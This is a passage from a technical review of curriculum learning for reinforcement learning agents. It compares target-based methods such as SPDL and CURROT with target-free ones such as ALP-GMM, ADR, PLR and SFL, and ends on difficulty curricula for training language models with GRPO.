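| ALP-GMM | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| Target alone | 21.0 | 22.1 |

SPDL can clearly work with a broad target. It earned more than twice the reward of agents that sampled from the target throughout, which failed whether or not they began with the arm-holding policy. ALP-GMM, which doesn't use a target, also did well, so most of the gain probably came from practising catchable throws first. Klink and colleagues describe the curricula's rewards as similar, but with PPO, SPDL scored over seven points higher than ALP-GMM, with standard errors below 1.

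### Why round robin could learn to catch

Eimer and colleagues used the same task as Klink and colleagues but got a different result. SPaCE learned faster, but round robin reached the same final reward without any curriculum. Both groups used the same implementation of PPO and numerically identical context ranges, although they labelled the numbers differently, but their experiments differed in several other ways.

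| | Klink and colleagues | Eimer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training instances | unlimited | 100 |
| Distribution | broad normal, clipped to the ranges | uniform |
| Discount factor | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Policy network | three layers of 64 units | two layers of 64 units |

The distributions differ more than they seem to. Clipping moves any value outside its range to the nearest limit, and with such large standard deviations, about three-quarters of draws have at least one of their three values at a limit. Uniform sampling almost never produces such draws, and it sends balls close to the arm's starting position nearly four times as often. When most of the reward depends on a catch, early successes with these nearby balls could determine whether the agent learns at all.

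Repeating 100 instances may also have helped, because an agent that catches a ball by luck soon gets a similar throw. The discount factor's effect is harder to predict. At 0.95, a catch many steps away counts for much less, which should slow learning, but the value estimates may also be less noisy.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Eimer and colleagues compare the two agents' rewards but don't discuss how many balls either one caught, and two agents can reach the same reward without both being good at the task. Someone could settle the matter by running round robin on 100 draws from the clipped normal distribution and on 100 uniform draws, with everything else equal.

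### How the KL penalty handles other shapes

If a designer cares equally about every gate width from 0.5 to 8, the natural target is uniform over that range. But if the curriculum's distribution p is normal, it gives some probability to widths outside the range, where the target gives none, so the KL divergence from p to the target is infinite. The designer has to truncate p or substitute a broad normal target, which doesn't weight all widths equally.

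A target with two peaks causes a different problem. Suppose half the target's probability is close to a gate position of −3 and half is close to 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. If p matches only one peak, the divergence is just ln 2, or about 0.69. If p is a normal distribution centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3, so that it spans both peaks, the divergence is about 18,000, because most of its draws fall where the target has almost no probability. The penalty therefore pushes p strongly towards covering only one of the peaks.

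Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues tested this in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using PointMass with narrow gates at −3 and 3. SPDL, which they call SPRL, settled on one peak of the target distribution, and its agents learned to pass through only one of the gates.

Letting p take any shape would not be enough. Suppose training starts with gate widths spread evenly between 6 and 8, and the target is an even spread between 0.5 and 2.5. Halfway along the path that KL divergence produces, about half the training gates are wide and half are narrow, so the agent gets almost none of the intermediate gates that a curriculum is supposed to provide. This happens because KL divergence compares the probabilities of each context separately, without accounting for how far apart contexts are. The problem doesn't appear with normal distributions because the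 path between two of them happens to pass through the intermediate widths.

The performance constraint has a similar weakness. The later version of SPDL requires a minimum average return, but an average of 5 can come from instances that all return 5 or from an even mix of 0s and 10s. In the mixed case, the agent practises only on instances it has already mastered and instances it can't yet do, with none of intermediate difficulty.

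### Moving training instances a short distance at a time

CURROT, the method that Klink and colleagues propose instead, measures the gap between distributions by how far probability would have to move. This measure is the Wasserstein distance, from a branch of mathematics called optimal transport. For two sets of N contexts, it is

$$W_2=\min_{\phi}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} d\big(c_n,c'_{\phi(n)}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

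where φ pairs each context in one set with a context in the other, and d is a distance between contexts that the designer chooses. Two gates of width 2 and 1 are 1 apart under this measure, instead of infinitely far apart as under KL divergence.

CURROT looks for the training distribution with the smallest Wasserstein distance to the target, under two conditions. The agent's expected return must be at least δ on every training instance, instead of on average, and the distribution may move by at most ε per update. In practice the distribution is a set of a few hundred contexts, called particles, and an update works as follows:

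1. Train the agent on contexts drawn from the particles and record the returns.
2. Estimate the return at any other context as a weighted average of recorded returns, with more weight on nearby contexts.
3. Replace each particle whose estimated return has fallen below δ with a context on which the agent recently succeeded.
4. Draw fresh points from the target and pair each particle with one, keeping the sum of squared distances as small as possible.
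5. Move each particle as close to its partner as it can get without travelling more than ε or dropping below δ.

For example, take a particle at gate width 4 whose partner is at 0.5, and an agent whose return is 1 plus the gate's width. With ε = 0.7 and δ = 4, the particle moves to 3.3 and then to 3, where the return is exactly 4, and stays there until the agent improves. If the target has two peaks, each particle moves toward the peak it is paired with, so the curriculum doesn't have to give up one peak to reach the other.

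Klink and colleagues compare CURROT with GRADIENT, a 2022 method from Huang and colleagues. GRADIENT also uses optimal transport, but it fixes the whole path from the starting distribution to the target in advance, and the agent's average return determines only how quickly training moves along it.

### CURROT on broad targets

On the two-gate PointMass task, agents trained with either CURROT or GRADIENT passed reliably through both gates. Agents trained only on the target stopped in front of the wall, and agents trained with uniform sampling headed for the gates but were too imprecise to get through reliably.

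A goal-reaching task had a broader target. The agent had to get within 0.05 units of goals spread uniformly over a square, and it got a reward only for success. The third context number set the permitted error, which could be as large as 18, so the curriculum could start with goals that were much easier to meet. At least 40% of the goal positions were out of reach.

CURROT had the highest success rate on the reachable goals of the curricula tested. Only an agent trained solely on reachable, high-precision goals did better, and that training required knowing in advance which goals those were. GRADIENT did much worse because its fixed path included more and more impossible goals as the permitted error shrank. SPDL's normal distribution spread over nearly the whole context space and met its average-return condition by including trivially easy goals throughout training.

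The target was also broad in a grid game in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. The target contained 15,360 of the 81,920 possible starting situations. CURROT and GRADIENT each learned the game in all 20 runs, while training on the target alone worked in only some runs. Three curricula that used no target, including VDS, learned more slowly than training on the target alone.

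The Stump Tracks obstacle course is the most relevant test of whether SPDL's curriculum or its target is at fault. Romac and colleagues gave SPDL a broad normal target there, and without expert knowledge it did no better than random sampling on either the mostly impossible or the mostly trivial version. Klink and colleagues later gave CURROT a uniform target on the same two versions. CURROT had the highest average of all the methods on both, and on one it was significantly better than ALP-GMM, the strongest method in the original benchmark.

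So a broad target is not in itself the obstacle. But CURROT differed from SPDL in several ways, including the shape of the target, the performance condition and the way training started. Uniform sampling was too hard for an untrained agent, so Klink and colleagues added a search for instances on which the agent could already reach the required return. They describe this search as similar in spirit to SPDL, which can also move towards easier instances early in training. However, in Romac and colleagues' tests without expert knowledge, SPDL began with a randomly placed normal distribution, whereas CURROT began with a uniform one.

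It is also unclear how much the uniform target contributed to CURROT's success. On the mostly trivial course, GRADIENT reached the uniform target but performed slightly worse than random sampling, though the difference was not significant. CURROT kept concentrating on instances at the edge of the agent's ability, which may explain its success better than the uniform target does.

### The choice of distance

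CURROT needs someone to define which contexts are close together. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that SPDL may depend on tasks changing gradually with the context, but does not test this assumption. Optimal transport makes the assumption explicit, and a maze experiment shows what happens when it is wrong.

In the maze, the context is the goal's position, and a long wall separates the easy goals from the target ones. A goal just across the wall is close in a straight line, but the path to it is long. The table gives the average final return on the target over 20 runs for three definitions of distance.

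| Distance between two goals | CURROT | GRADIENT |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest walkable path | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Difference in the best possible return | 0 | 0.55 |
| Straight line, with wall squares raised | 0 | 0.01 |

When CURROT also had to keep its training goals varied, the score in the second row rose to between 0.38 and 0.45, but the straight-line score stayed at 0. An expert can compute walking distances in a simple maze, but for the key-and-door game, Klink and colleagues had to hand-design a distance that accounted for how the key and door interact.

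The choice is harder when the context contains more numbers. *Tracking Control for a Spherical Pendulum via Curriculum Reinforcement Learning (2023)* applies CURROT to a pendulum that must follow a given path, where the context is a long list of numbers describing the path. A central part of its experiments compares straight-line distance with Mahalanobis distance, which weights differences between contexts according to a chosen covariance matrix.

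### Choosing instances that help with the target

ProCuRL-Target, a 2024 method from Tzannetos and colleagues, instead scores individual instances by how much practice on them should improve the agent's performance on the target. It drops the assumption in their earlier method, ProCuRL, that practice on one instance has no effect on others.

Write g(c) for the direction in which practice on context c changes the policy's parameters. A small step in that direction improves the return on a target context c\* in proportion to the inner product of g(c) and g(c\*), which is large when both contexts call for similar changes. For a simple learner on one-step tasks with two actions, this product splits into three factors:

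$$Z(c)\cdot Z(c^*)\cdot \text{similarity}(c,c^*),\qquad Z(c)=\frac{V(c)}{V^*(c)}\big(V^*(c)-V(c)\big).$$

V is the agent's current return and V\* is the best possible return. Z is ProCuRL's original score, which favours instances of intermediate difficulty. The practical version assumes that the maximum return is the same in every context, takes V from the agent's value function and sets the similarity to exp(−distance). It then samples pairs of training and target contexts, favouring those with high products.

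Suppose the agent succeeds 1% of the time on the target gate, 20% of the time on a gate at distance 1 and 50% of the time on a gate at distance 2. Without Z(c\*), which is the same for all three gates, their scores are 0.01, 0.059 and 0.034, so the agent mostly practises the gate at distance 1. If its success on the target rises to 10% while the others stay the same, the target's score becomes 0.09 and the agent mostly practises the target instead.

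The factor Z(c\*) matters when there are several targets, because it directs practice towards those the agent is part-way to solving. On a two-gate PointMass task, the method alternated between the gates. Once the agent masters every target, Z(c\*) approaches zero and sampling becomes nearly uniform. In the experiments, training moved back towards uniform sampling after the agent succeeded, whereas CURROT kept approaching the target. Renewed practice on other gates might protect against forgetting, but each agent was tested only on its own target.

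Tzannetos and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks, with 10 to 25 runs each:

- On PointMass with a single target, ProCuRL-Target learned fastest, and CURROT and GRADIENT eventually caught up.
- On PointMass with two targets, those three methods did best.
- On the goal-reaching task with a uniform spread of precise goals, ProCuRL-Target came first and CURROT did best among the rest.
- On a set of six grid games in which only the hardest counted, ProCuRL-Target won by a large margin.
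- On the mostly trivial stump course with a uniform target, ProCuRL-Target and a version of it that ignores the target shared first place.

The result on the stump course supports the suspicion about CURROT. When the target covers the whole space, information about the target may add nothing to a rule that already favours instances of intermediate difficulty.

### One budget for many disturbances

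*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* uses a single number as its target, but that number covers a whole set of environments. The context is a robustness budget b, and the target is the value b_max. The budget limits how far the environment's behaviour may depart from the simulator's at each step, measured by KL divergence. The agent maximises its return in the worst environment that the budget allows.

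The method, DR-SPCRL, raises the budget by

$$b_{t+1}=b_t+\lambda\Big(2\alpha\,(b_{\max}-b_t)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta\Big).$$

The first term in the brackets pulls the budget towards its target. The second term estimates how much return the agent would lose per unit of extra budget. A second network supplies β, and β̄ is the average of β over recent experience.

With made-up values of b_max = 0.5, α = 10, λ = 0.01 and a loss term of 2, the pull on a budget of 0.1 is 8, and one update raises the budget to 0.16. The budget stops growing at 0.4, where the pull has dropped to 2 and equals the loss term. If the agent learns to cope better and the loss term falls to 1, the budget can grow to 0.45. A larger α brings the budget closer to the target, but the budget may then grow faster than the agent can learn.

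The tests used disturbances that the agents had not seen in training. One test replaced 10% to 50% of the agent's actions with random ones, and another distorted its observations with noise. The third changed each physical setting of the simulator, with a maximum change that ranged from 10% to 50%. The table gives average returns over five PPO runs for the largest physical changes.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Full budget from the start | Random budgets | DR-SPCRL |
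|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 386 | 478 | 448 | 935 |
| Walker2d | 611 | 293 | 368 | 636 |
| Humanoid | 127 | 128 | 132 | 215 |
| Hopper | 416 | 267 | 313 | 474 |

On two of the four robots, training with the full budget from the start did worse than ignoring robustness. DR-SPCRL had the highest average in nearly all of the 60 combinations of robot and disturbance, with a reported average gain of 24.1%. Some of these leads are uncertain. On Humanoid, the 95% confidence interval is 215 ± 113, and on Walker2d the difference from ordinary PPO is well within the spread between runs.

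These results show that a gradual approach can produce an agent that handles a range of unfamiliar conditions. They don't transfer directly to gates of different widths, because a robust policy is one way of acting that works under every disturbance, while an agent in PointMass has to act differently at different gates.

### What the expert still supplies

None of these methods removes the need for expert knowledge, but they ask for different things.

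| Method | Target | Notion of similarity | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDL | mean and spread of a normal distribution | none stated | starting distribution, step limit, ζ or a minimum average return |
| CURROT | sample points from any distribution | distance between contexts | minimum return, step length, a manageable start or a search for one |
| ProCuRL-Target | sample points from any distribution | similarity function | highest possible return, strength of preference for high scores |
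| DR-SPCRL | largest budget | how to measure departures from the simulator | starting budget, α, λ |

Klink and colleagues offer rough starting values for CURROT. They searched for the minimum return around half of the maximum reward, and for the step length around 5% of the largest distance between two contexts. The similarity function in ProCuRL-Target is easier to set up, but it depends on units. Measuring gate positions in centimetres instead of metres would make nearly all pairs of gates look unrelated.

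A uniform target requires less knowledge from the expert than a narrow one, since the expert needs to know only the bounds of the instance space. However, it doesn't emphasize the instances that matter most. CURROT and ProCuRL-Target accept sample points from any distribution, so a designer could combine the two targets by taking half the points from the hard PointMass gate and half from the whole space, though neither paper tested this.

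## Do curricula without a target distribution generalise better than uniform sampling?

SPDL, CURROT and ProCuRL-Target steer training towards a target distribution. A designer who cares equally about every instance can drop the target and choose instances using only the agent's results. The baseline for such a curriculum is uniform sampling, which has nothing to tune and often matches the test distribution exactly. In published comparisons, curricula without a target usually do better than uniform sampling when much of the instance space is too hard for the agent, but uniform sampling often does just as well when most instances are easy.

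### Sampling where returns are changing

ALP-GMM gives the agent instances on which its returns are changing fastest. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, measure this change after every episode. The method finds the closest context it has tried before and computes

$$\text{ALP}=|r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}|,$$

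where the two terms are the returns on the new context and the earlier one. ALP stands for absolute learning progress. A rise from 40 to 120 scores 80, and so does a fall from 120 to 40, so the agent also gets extra practice where it is starting to forget.

Every 250 episodes, ALP-GMM fits a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping normal distributions, to the latest 250 contexts and their scores. It then picks one of these distributions, favouring those with high average scores, and draws the next context from it. It samples one context in five uniformly instead, so that it can detect progress elsewhere.

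The score can't distinguish learning from luck. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and an agent that isn't improving succeeds on some instance with probability p. Two episodes have different results with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average score is 0.5 when p is 0.5. This may do little harm, because instances that the agent solves about half the time are often good for practice.

Portelas and colleagues tested the method on Stump Tracks, the obstacle course that Romac and colleagues later used. They trained a two-legged walker for 20 million steps, with 32 runs per method, and raised the maximum stump height to add impossible instances. The test instances always covered the original range, from 0 to 3. The table gives the average percentage of test instances that the walker mastered.

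| Maximum height in training | ALP-GMM | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.6 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 12.6 |

In the first row, uniform sampling trained on the same distribution as the test and still mastered less than half as many instances. But when a larger, four-legged walker took the same course, uniform sampling and ALP-GMM both mastered nearly 100% of the test instances, with no significant difference between them.

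The methods differed again on a harder course with 12 context parameters, two of which only set colours. After 80 million steps, the four-legged walker had mastered 80% of the test instances with ALP-GMM and significantly fewer with uniform sampling.

The same experiments included a hand-made curriculum that moved a window of instances from easy to hard. With the two-legged walker, it led for the first 10 million steps, but then its score fell quickly. With the four-legged walker, it did significantly worse than uniform sampling. Portelas and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because the window stayed on the hardest instances once it reached them.

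ALP-GMM also did well in TeachMyAgent, where it hardly needed expert input. Romac and colleagues found that after 5 million steps on the mostly impossible course, it already scored about twice as high as uniform sampling. But this is not independent confirmation, since three of ALP-GMM's four developers also worked on the benchmark.

### Widening the range step by step

Automatic domain randomisation (ADR), from OpenAI, starts with a single instance and widens the range of each context number as the agent learns. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how ADR adjusts the ranges:

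1. Pick one context number at random, and either its lower or its upper bound.
2. Fix the number at that bound, draw the others from their current ranges and run the agent.
3. After enough episodes at the bound, average the results.
4. Move the bound outwards by a fixed step if the average is above a high threshold, or inwards if it is below a low one.

In other episodes, the curriculum draws each context parameter from its current range, so it ends up sampling uniformly over the box of contexts the agent can handle.

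A hard region can block this expansion, as it did on Romac and colleagues' rugged course. Suppose a context parameter can go up to 10, training starts at 2, and every value between 4 and 5 is impossible. With steps of 0.5, the upper bound reaches 4.5, the agent fails there, and the bound moves back to 4. The agent never practises values from 5 to 10, even if they are easy. A step of 1.5 would move the bound from 3.5 to 5, past the obstacle, but the designer would have to know in advance that this step size was needed.

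OpenAI's main comparison used a robot hand that had to turn a block to a series of requested orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes, or when the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The baseline trained on fixed ranges set manually. The table gives average successes over 500 simulated trials and 10 trials on the real robot.

| Training | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges, 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
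| ADR, 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longer run with more computation | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated test used ranges very similar to the hand-set ones, which gave the baseline an advantage. On the real robot, ADR did much better with the same training time. However, the baseline wasn't well tuned for this robot, because the team had changed the hardware without adjusting the hand-set ranges. An older policy trained with the same ranges averaged 18.8 successes before the change and only 4.0 after it.

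ADR's ranges were also at least 1.6 times as wide on average, so its advantage could come from their width rather than their gradual growth. To separate the two effects, the team took ADR's ranges from four points in training and trained new policies from scratch on each fixed set. ADR reached high performance in simulation sooner than any of these policies, and those with wider fixed ranges learned more slowly. Gradual widening therefore saved training time. The experiment doesn't show whether gradual widening improved the final policy on the real robot, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

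### Regret and its substitutes

Other curricula look for instances where the agent falls furthest short of what is possible. This shortfall is called regret:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,c)=J(\pi^*_c,c)-J(\pi,c),$$

where π is the current policy and π\*\_c is the best possible policy for context c. If the best policy would earn 60 on a gate and the agent earns 20, its regret is 40. On an impassable gate where nobody can earn more than 15, an agent that earns 15 has no regret. Choosing instances with high regret therefore avoids impossible instances as well as mastered ones.

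Unsupervised environment design (UED) treats training as a game in which one player picks instances to maximise the agent's regret and the agent tries to minimise it. If the game reaches an equilibrium, the agent's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. This is a stronger result than high average performance, but training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

Calculating regret requires the best possible return on every instance, and a designer who already had policies that achieved it wouldn't need to train an agent. Practical methods therefore estimate regret. PAIRED (Dennis et al., 2020) trains a second agent on the same instances and uses the gap between the two agents' returns as the estimate. A third network learns to build instances where this gap is large. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PAIRED as slow to adapt and contrasts it with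 Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which only chooses among instances the agent has already encountered and doesn't build new ones.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, score each instance by the average size of the errors in the agent's value estimates during its last episode there. Large errors mean that the return differed from what the value function predicted, so the agent may still have something to learn. The score takes no account of whether the return was higher or lower than predicted. With the simplest settings, the probability of replaying instance i is

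$$P(i)=(1-\rho)\,\frac{1/\text{rank}_i}{\sum_j 1/\text{rank}_j}+\rho\,\frac{\text{age}_i}{\sum_j \text{age}_j}.$$

The rank is 1 for the highest score, and the age is the number of episodes since the agent last practised the instance. The second term is included because old scores were measured on an earlier version of the agent. Suppose three instances rank first, second and third, with ages of 10, 30 and 60 episodes. If ρ = 0.1, their probabilities are about 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22.

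Jiang and colleagues compared PLR with uniform sampling on the 16 Procgen games, with 10 runs per game. Both methods used the same 200 training levels and differed only in how often the agent practised each one. PLR significantly improved scores on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games. They also report a 76% improvement over standard training, but that was for PLR combined with a method that alters the agent's input images.

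The original PLR has no worst-case guarantee. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* adds one for robust PLR, a modified version that tests the agent on new random instances but trains it only on replayed ones. The guarantee depends on true regret, which PLR has to estimate.

### What the substitutes measure

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked two common estimates. Positive value loss (PVL) averages the value errors, counting only those where the agent did better than predicted. MaxMC is the highest return the agent has achieved on an instance minus the current value estimate, averaged over the episode.

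MaxMC can overestimate or underestimate regret. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting. If the agent always solves an instance but its value function predicts 0.7, MaxMC gives 0.3 when the true regret is 0. If the agent has never solved a solvable instance and its value function predicts 0, MaxMC gives 0 when the true regret is 1.

Rutherford and colleagues built JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot uses distance sensors to navigate around obstacles. They collected 2,500 instances with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with how much the agent could learn from an instance, and PVL correlated only weakly. The researchers suspect that the robot sees too little of its surroundings to estimate values accurately.

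As a result, the curricula mostly replayed instances the agent had already mastered. The average success rate on PLR's stored instances was about 85%. For ACCEL, which extends PLR by making small changes to high-scoring instances, it was 94% to 97%.

### Choosing instances the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues replaced these estimates with p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. They call this score learnability, and ProCuRL uses the same formula. The table compares it with true regret, assuming that a perfect policy always succeeds on any solvable instance.

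| Instance | p | Regret | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, never solved so far | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nearly mastered | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Regret and learnability differ most on solvable instances that the agent has never solved. Regret ranks these instances first, while learnability excludes them until the agent succeeds at least once. Learnability has the practical advantage that it can be used without knowing which instances are solvable.

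Sampling for learnability (SFL) runs the agent on thousands of random instances without training on them, and stores those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on an instance. The agent then trains on the stored instances, in some tasks mixed with new random ones, until the next selection. In JaxNav, the average success rate on the selected instances was 59%.

Selection takes a lot of simulation. In JaxNav with one robot, each round of selection simulates 5,000 instances for 2,000 steps each, or 10 million steps in total. The agent trains for only about 6.6 million steps before the next round. JaxNav can simulate thousands of instances in parallel, so a whole SFL run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for uniform sampling. In a slow simulator, the extra simulation time could outweigh the benefit.

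### Averages and worst cases

In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm with uniform sampling and then used the same settings for every curriculum, so the comparison was fair to uniform sampling.

They also measured performance on each agent's worst instances. They ran each agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable instances, picked out the worst few per cent, and tested it on those again. The second test matters because some instances would be in the worst group only through bad luck.

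Testing agents on the instances they solve least often can reverse a ranking based on average success. Suppose one agent always solves 99% of instances and never solves the rest, while another solves every instance 98% of the time. The first has the higher average, but its success rate on its worst 1% of instances is 0%, compared with 98% for the second.

In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates over 10 runs, but SFL did better than uniform sampling, PLR and ACCEL on the worst instances. The pattern was much the same over 10 runs in MiniGrid, a set of grid mazes. Most methods performed similarly on hand-designed test mazes, but SFL did significantly better on the worst random mazes.

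With four robots moving at once, the existing regret-based curricula did not beat uniform sampling over five runs. SFL did, but the runs had equal numbers of policy updates instead of equal computing time, and an SFL run took about 25 hours compared with 18 for ACCEL. SFL also beat uniform sampling and PLR on XLand-MiniGrid, where the rules and goals vary as well as the layout. That comparison used five runs and gave SFL and PLR the same computing time.

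SFL lost its advantage when Rutherford and colleagues tested agents on easier MiniGrid mazes, with at most 30 walls instead of 60, where all the methods performed about equally well. In JaxNav, SFL kept its lead even with half the usual maximum number of obstacles, probably because steering the robot is difficult in any layout.

Much of the gain from scoring instances by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, comes from skipping instances that the agent always or never solves. Rutherford and colleagues also tried a score that treated all success rates strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good. It did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat the existing regret-based methods on JaxNav and XLand-MiniGrid.

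Selecting instances by true regret also worked well when the experimenters supplied it. In JaxNav, a version of SFL that favoured low success rates and sampled only solvable instances matched standard SFL. When it could also sample unsolvable instances, it performed poorly because it kept choosing them. The theory behind regret may therefore be sound, even though the measures usually substituted for regret are not.

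SFL works only when each episode ends in success or failure and the task itself has no randomness. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of returns for other tasks, but they didn't test this.

### How a curriculum can distort expectations

Curricula that change how often each instance appears can also teach the agent something false. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car on roads that occasionally have ice the car can't see. A curriculum may include more icy roads because they are harder, so the car learns to expect ice and drives too slowly in good weather.

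The effect follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose 5% of real bends are icy, and a shiny surface appears on 80% of icy bends and 20% of dry ones. A shiny bend then has a 17% chance of being icy. If the curriculum puts ice on half the bends, a shiny bend in training has an 80% chance of being icy, and the agent learns to drive for those odds.

The problem arises only with features that the agent can't observe or infer from what has happened so far. An agent that receives the gate's position in PointMass doesn't need to guess it, so changing how often each position appears can't mislead it in this way. (It can still leave the agent short of practice at some positions.)

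Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game in which an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 when it is, and the banana is correct the rest of the time and earns 10. Always choosing the banana therefore earns more on average (3.0) than always choosing the apple (2.1). But if a curriculum made the apple correct more than about 77% of the time, the apple would be the better choice.

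Over 10 runs, agents trained with robust PLR did worst because the curriculum kept changing which fruit was the better choice. Agents trained by random sampling from the real distribution reached a return of only about 1.0 because they struggled to get through the rooms. A simple correction did better than both by letting the curriculum choose the rooms but drawing the correct fruit from the real distribution.

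With ice, this correction has a cost, because the agent rarely gets to practise on icy roads. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose SAMPLR, which lets the curriculum add ice but changes what the agent learns from each step:

1. The car drives on a road that the curriculum has chosen.
2. At each step, SAMPLR calculates how likely different patterns of ice would be in the real world, given what the car has experienced so far.
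3. It draws one of these patterns and copies the car's exact position and speed into a second simulator with that ice.
4. It applies the car's action there, and the agent learns from the resulting reward and next state.

The curriculum determines which situations the car gets into, but the car learns what to expect in them from the real distribution. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the resulting policy is close to optimal for the real distribution, even in rare situations. SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any state, and knowledge or an estimate of how common ice really is.

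They tested it on simulated Formula 1 tracks, with 10 runs per method. In training, ice covered about 6% of the track on average. The table gives average returns, with standard errors in brackets. "Simple correction" means robust PLR with ice drawn from the real distribution.

| Ice on the test track | Random sampling | Robust PLR | Simple correction | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| realistic mix | 581 (23) | 543 (21) | 618 (6) | 616 (6) |
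| 20% | 332 (63) | 323 (60) | 363 (15) | 393 (13) |
| 40% | 95 (41) | 43 (38) | 75 (39) | 195 (11) |
| 60% | −76 (24) | −115 (12) | −79 (25) | −1 (17) |

Robust PLR had the lowest average in every row. With the realistic mix of ice, SAMPLR's lead over random sampling is too small to be certain. With 40% ice, SAMPLR scored about twice as much as random sampling. An average over realistic conditions would not have shown most of this benefit, since heavy ice is rare.

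The uncorrected curriculum gave the car less ice than random sampling did, which is the opposite of the mistake in the original example. Jiang and colleagues think this is because dry tracks give higher returns, which raise the estimates of regret. The direction of the bias can therefore be hard to predict.

### Environment design in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still commonly build on PLR. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) alternates between new random instances and replayed ones, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses PLR's combination of score and age to decide which stored instances to replay.

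Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, add information about which instances are harder than others. Their method, PATH, uses a graph that links instances to harder versions of themselves, such as the same maze with up to five more walls. The agent follows many paths through this graph at once. When its average return on an instance passes a threshold, that path continues to a randomly chosen harder version. If the agent uses up its attempts without passing, the path ends and a new one starts from an easy instance.

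After enough paths have ended, PATH enters a second phase in which it favours instances with high PVL. When the agent masters an instance, PATH adds several harder versions of it. PATH also keeps returning to easy instances, which helps the agent relearn anything it has forgotten.

Liu and Chen tested each method on 1,000 random instances per task, with five runs and 20,000 policy updates. The MiniGrid mazes had up to 60 walls. In BipedalWalker, eight context numbers described gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The table gives the percentage of instances solved.

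| Task | Uniform sampling | PLR | ACCEL | PATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 95.0 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 99.4 |
| BipedalWalker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

Uniform sampling already solved most of the mazes, failing on about 50 in 1,000 compared with 6 for PATH. On BipedalWalker, most of the terrains were too hard for every method, and the relative gain was much larger. PATH also solved about 98% of the mazes designed by hand to be difficult, compared with about 80% for PLR and ACCEL.

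Active refinement, PATH's second phase, can't explain the MiniGrid results, because training ended before PATH reached that phase. On BipedalWalker, PATH switched to the second phase after about 8,000 updates, and agents that stayed in the first phase solved fewer random terrains. However, updates took nearly twice as long when agents trained in the second phase from the start.

PATH also requires someone to specify which changes make an instance harder, which uniform sampling and PLR don't. ACCEL makes similar changes, but doesn't require the agent to master one version before moving to the next. A useful additional baseline for testing whether PATH needs its graph would draw mazes at random up to a limit on the number of walls, and raise that limit whenever the agent solved most of them.

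## Does ordering problems by difficulty help language models beyond the problems they train on?

Researchers now also use curricula to choose training problems for language models, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic, where a program can check the final answer. This training can be described in the same terms as PointMass. The model is the policy, each prompt is a context, and the pool of prompts is a fixed instance set. In each episode, the model writes one answer, and the reward is usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

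Some prompts have a natural numerical context. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target value, so the count of given numbers can serve as the context. A model trained on problems with two to five numbers has to extrapolate when tested on six. Most competition problems have no such context, so designers can only rank them by difficulty.

### Why some problems give no learning signal

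Most of these studies train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where r_i is the answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

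Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.62 and each wrong one gets −0.54. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

If the model solves a prompt with probability p, all eight rewards are equal with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.1 and 85% when p is 0.02. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) measured how often this happens with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on DeepScaleR, a pool of 37,970 maths problems. Before training, the model made eight attempts at each problem. All eight failed on 34% of the problems and all eight succeeded on 17%.

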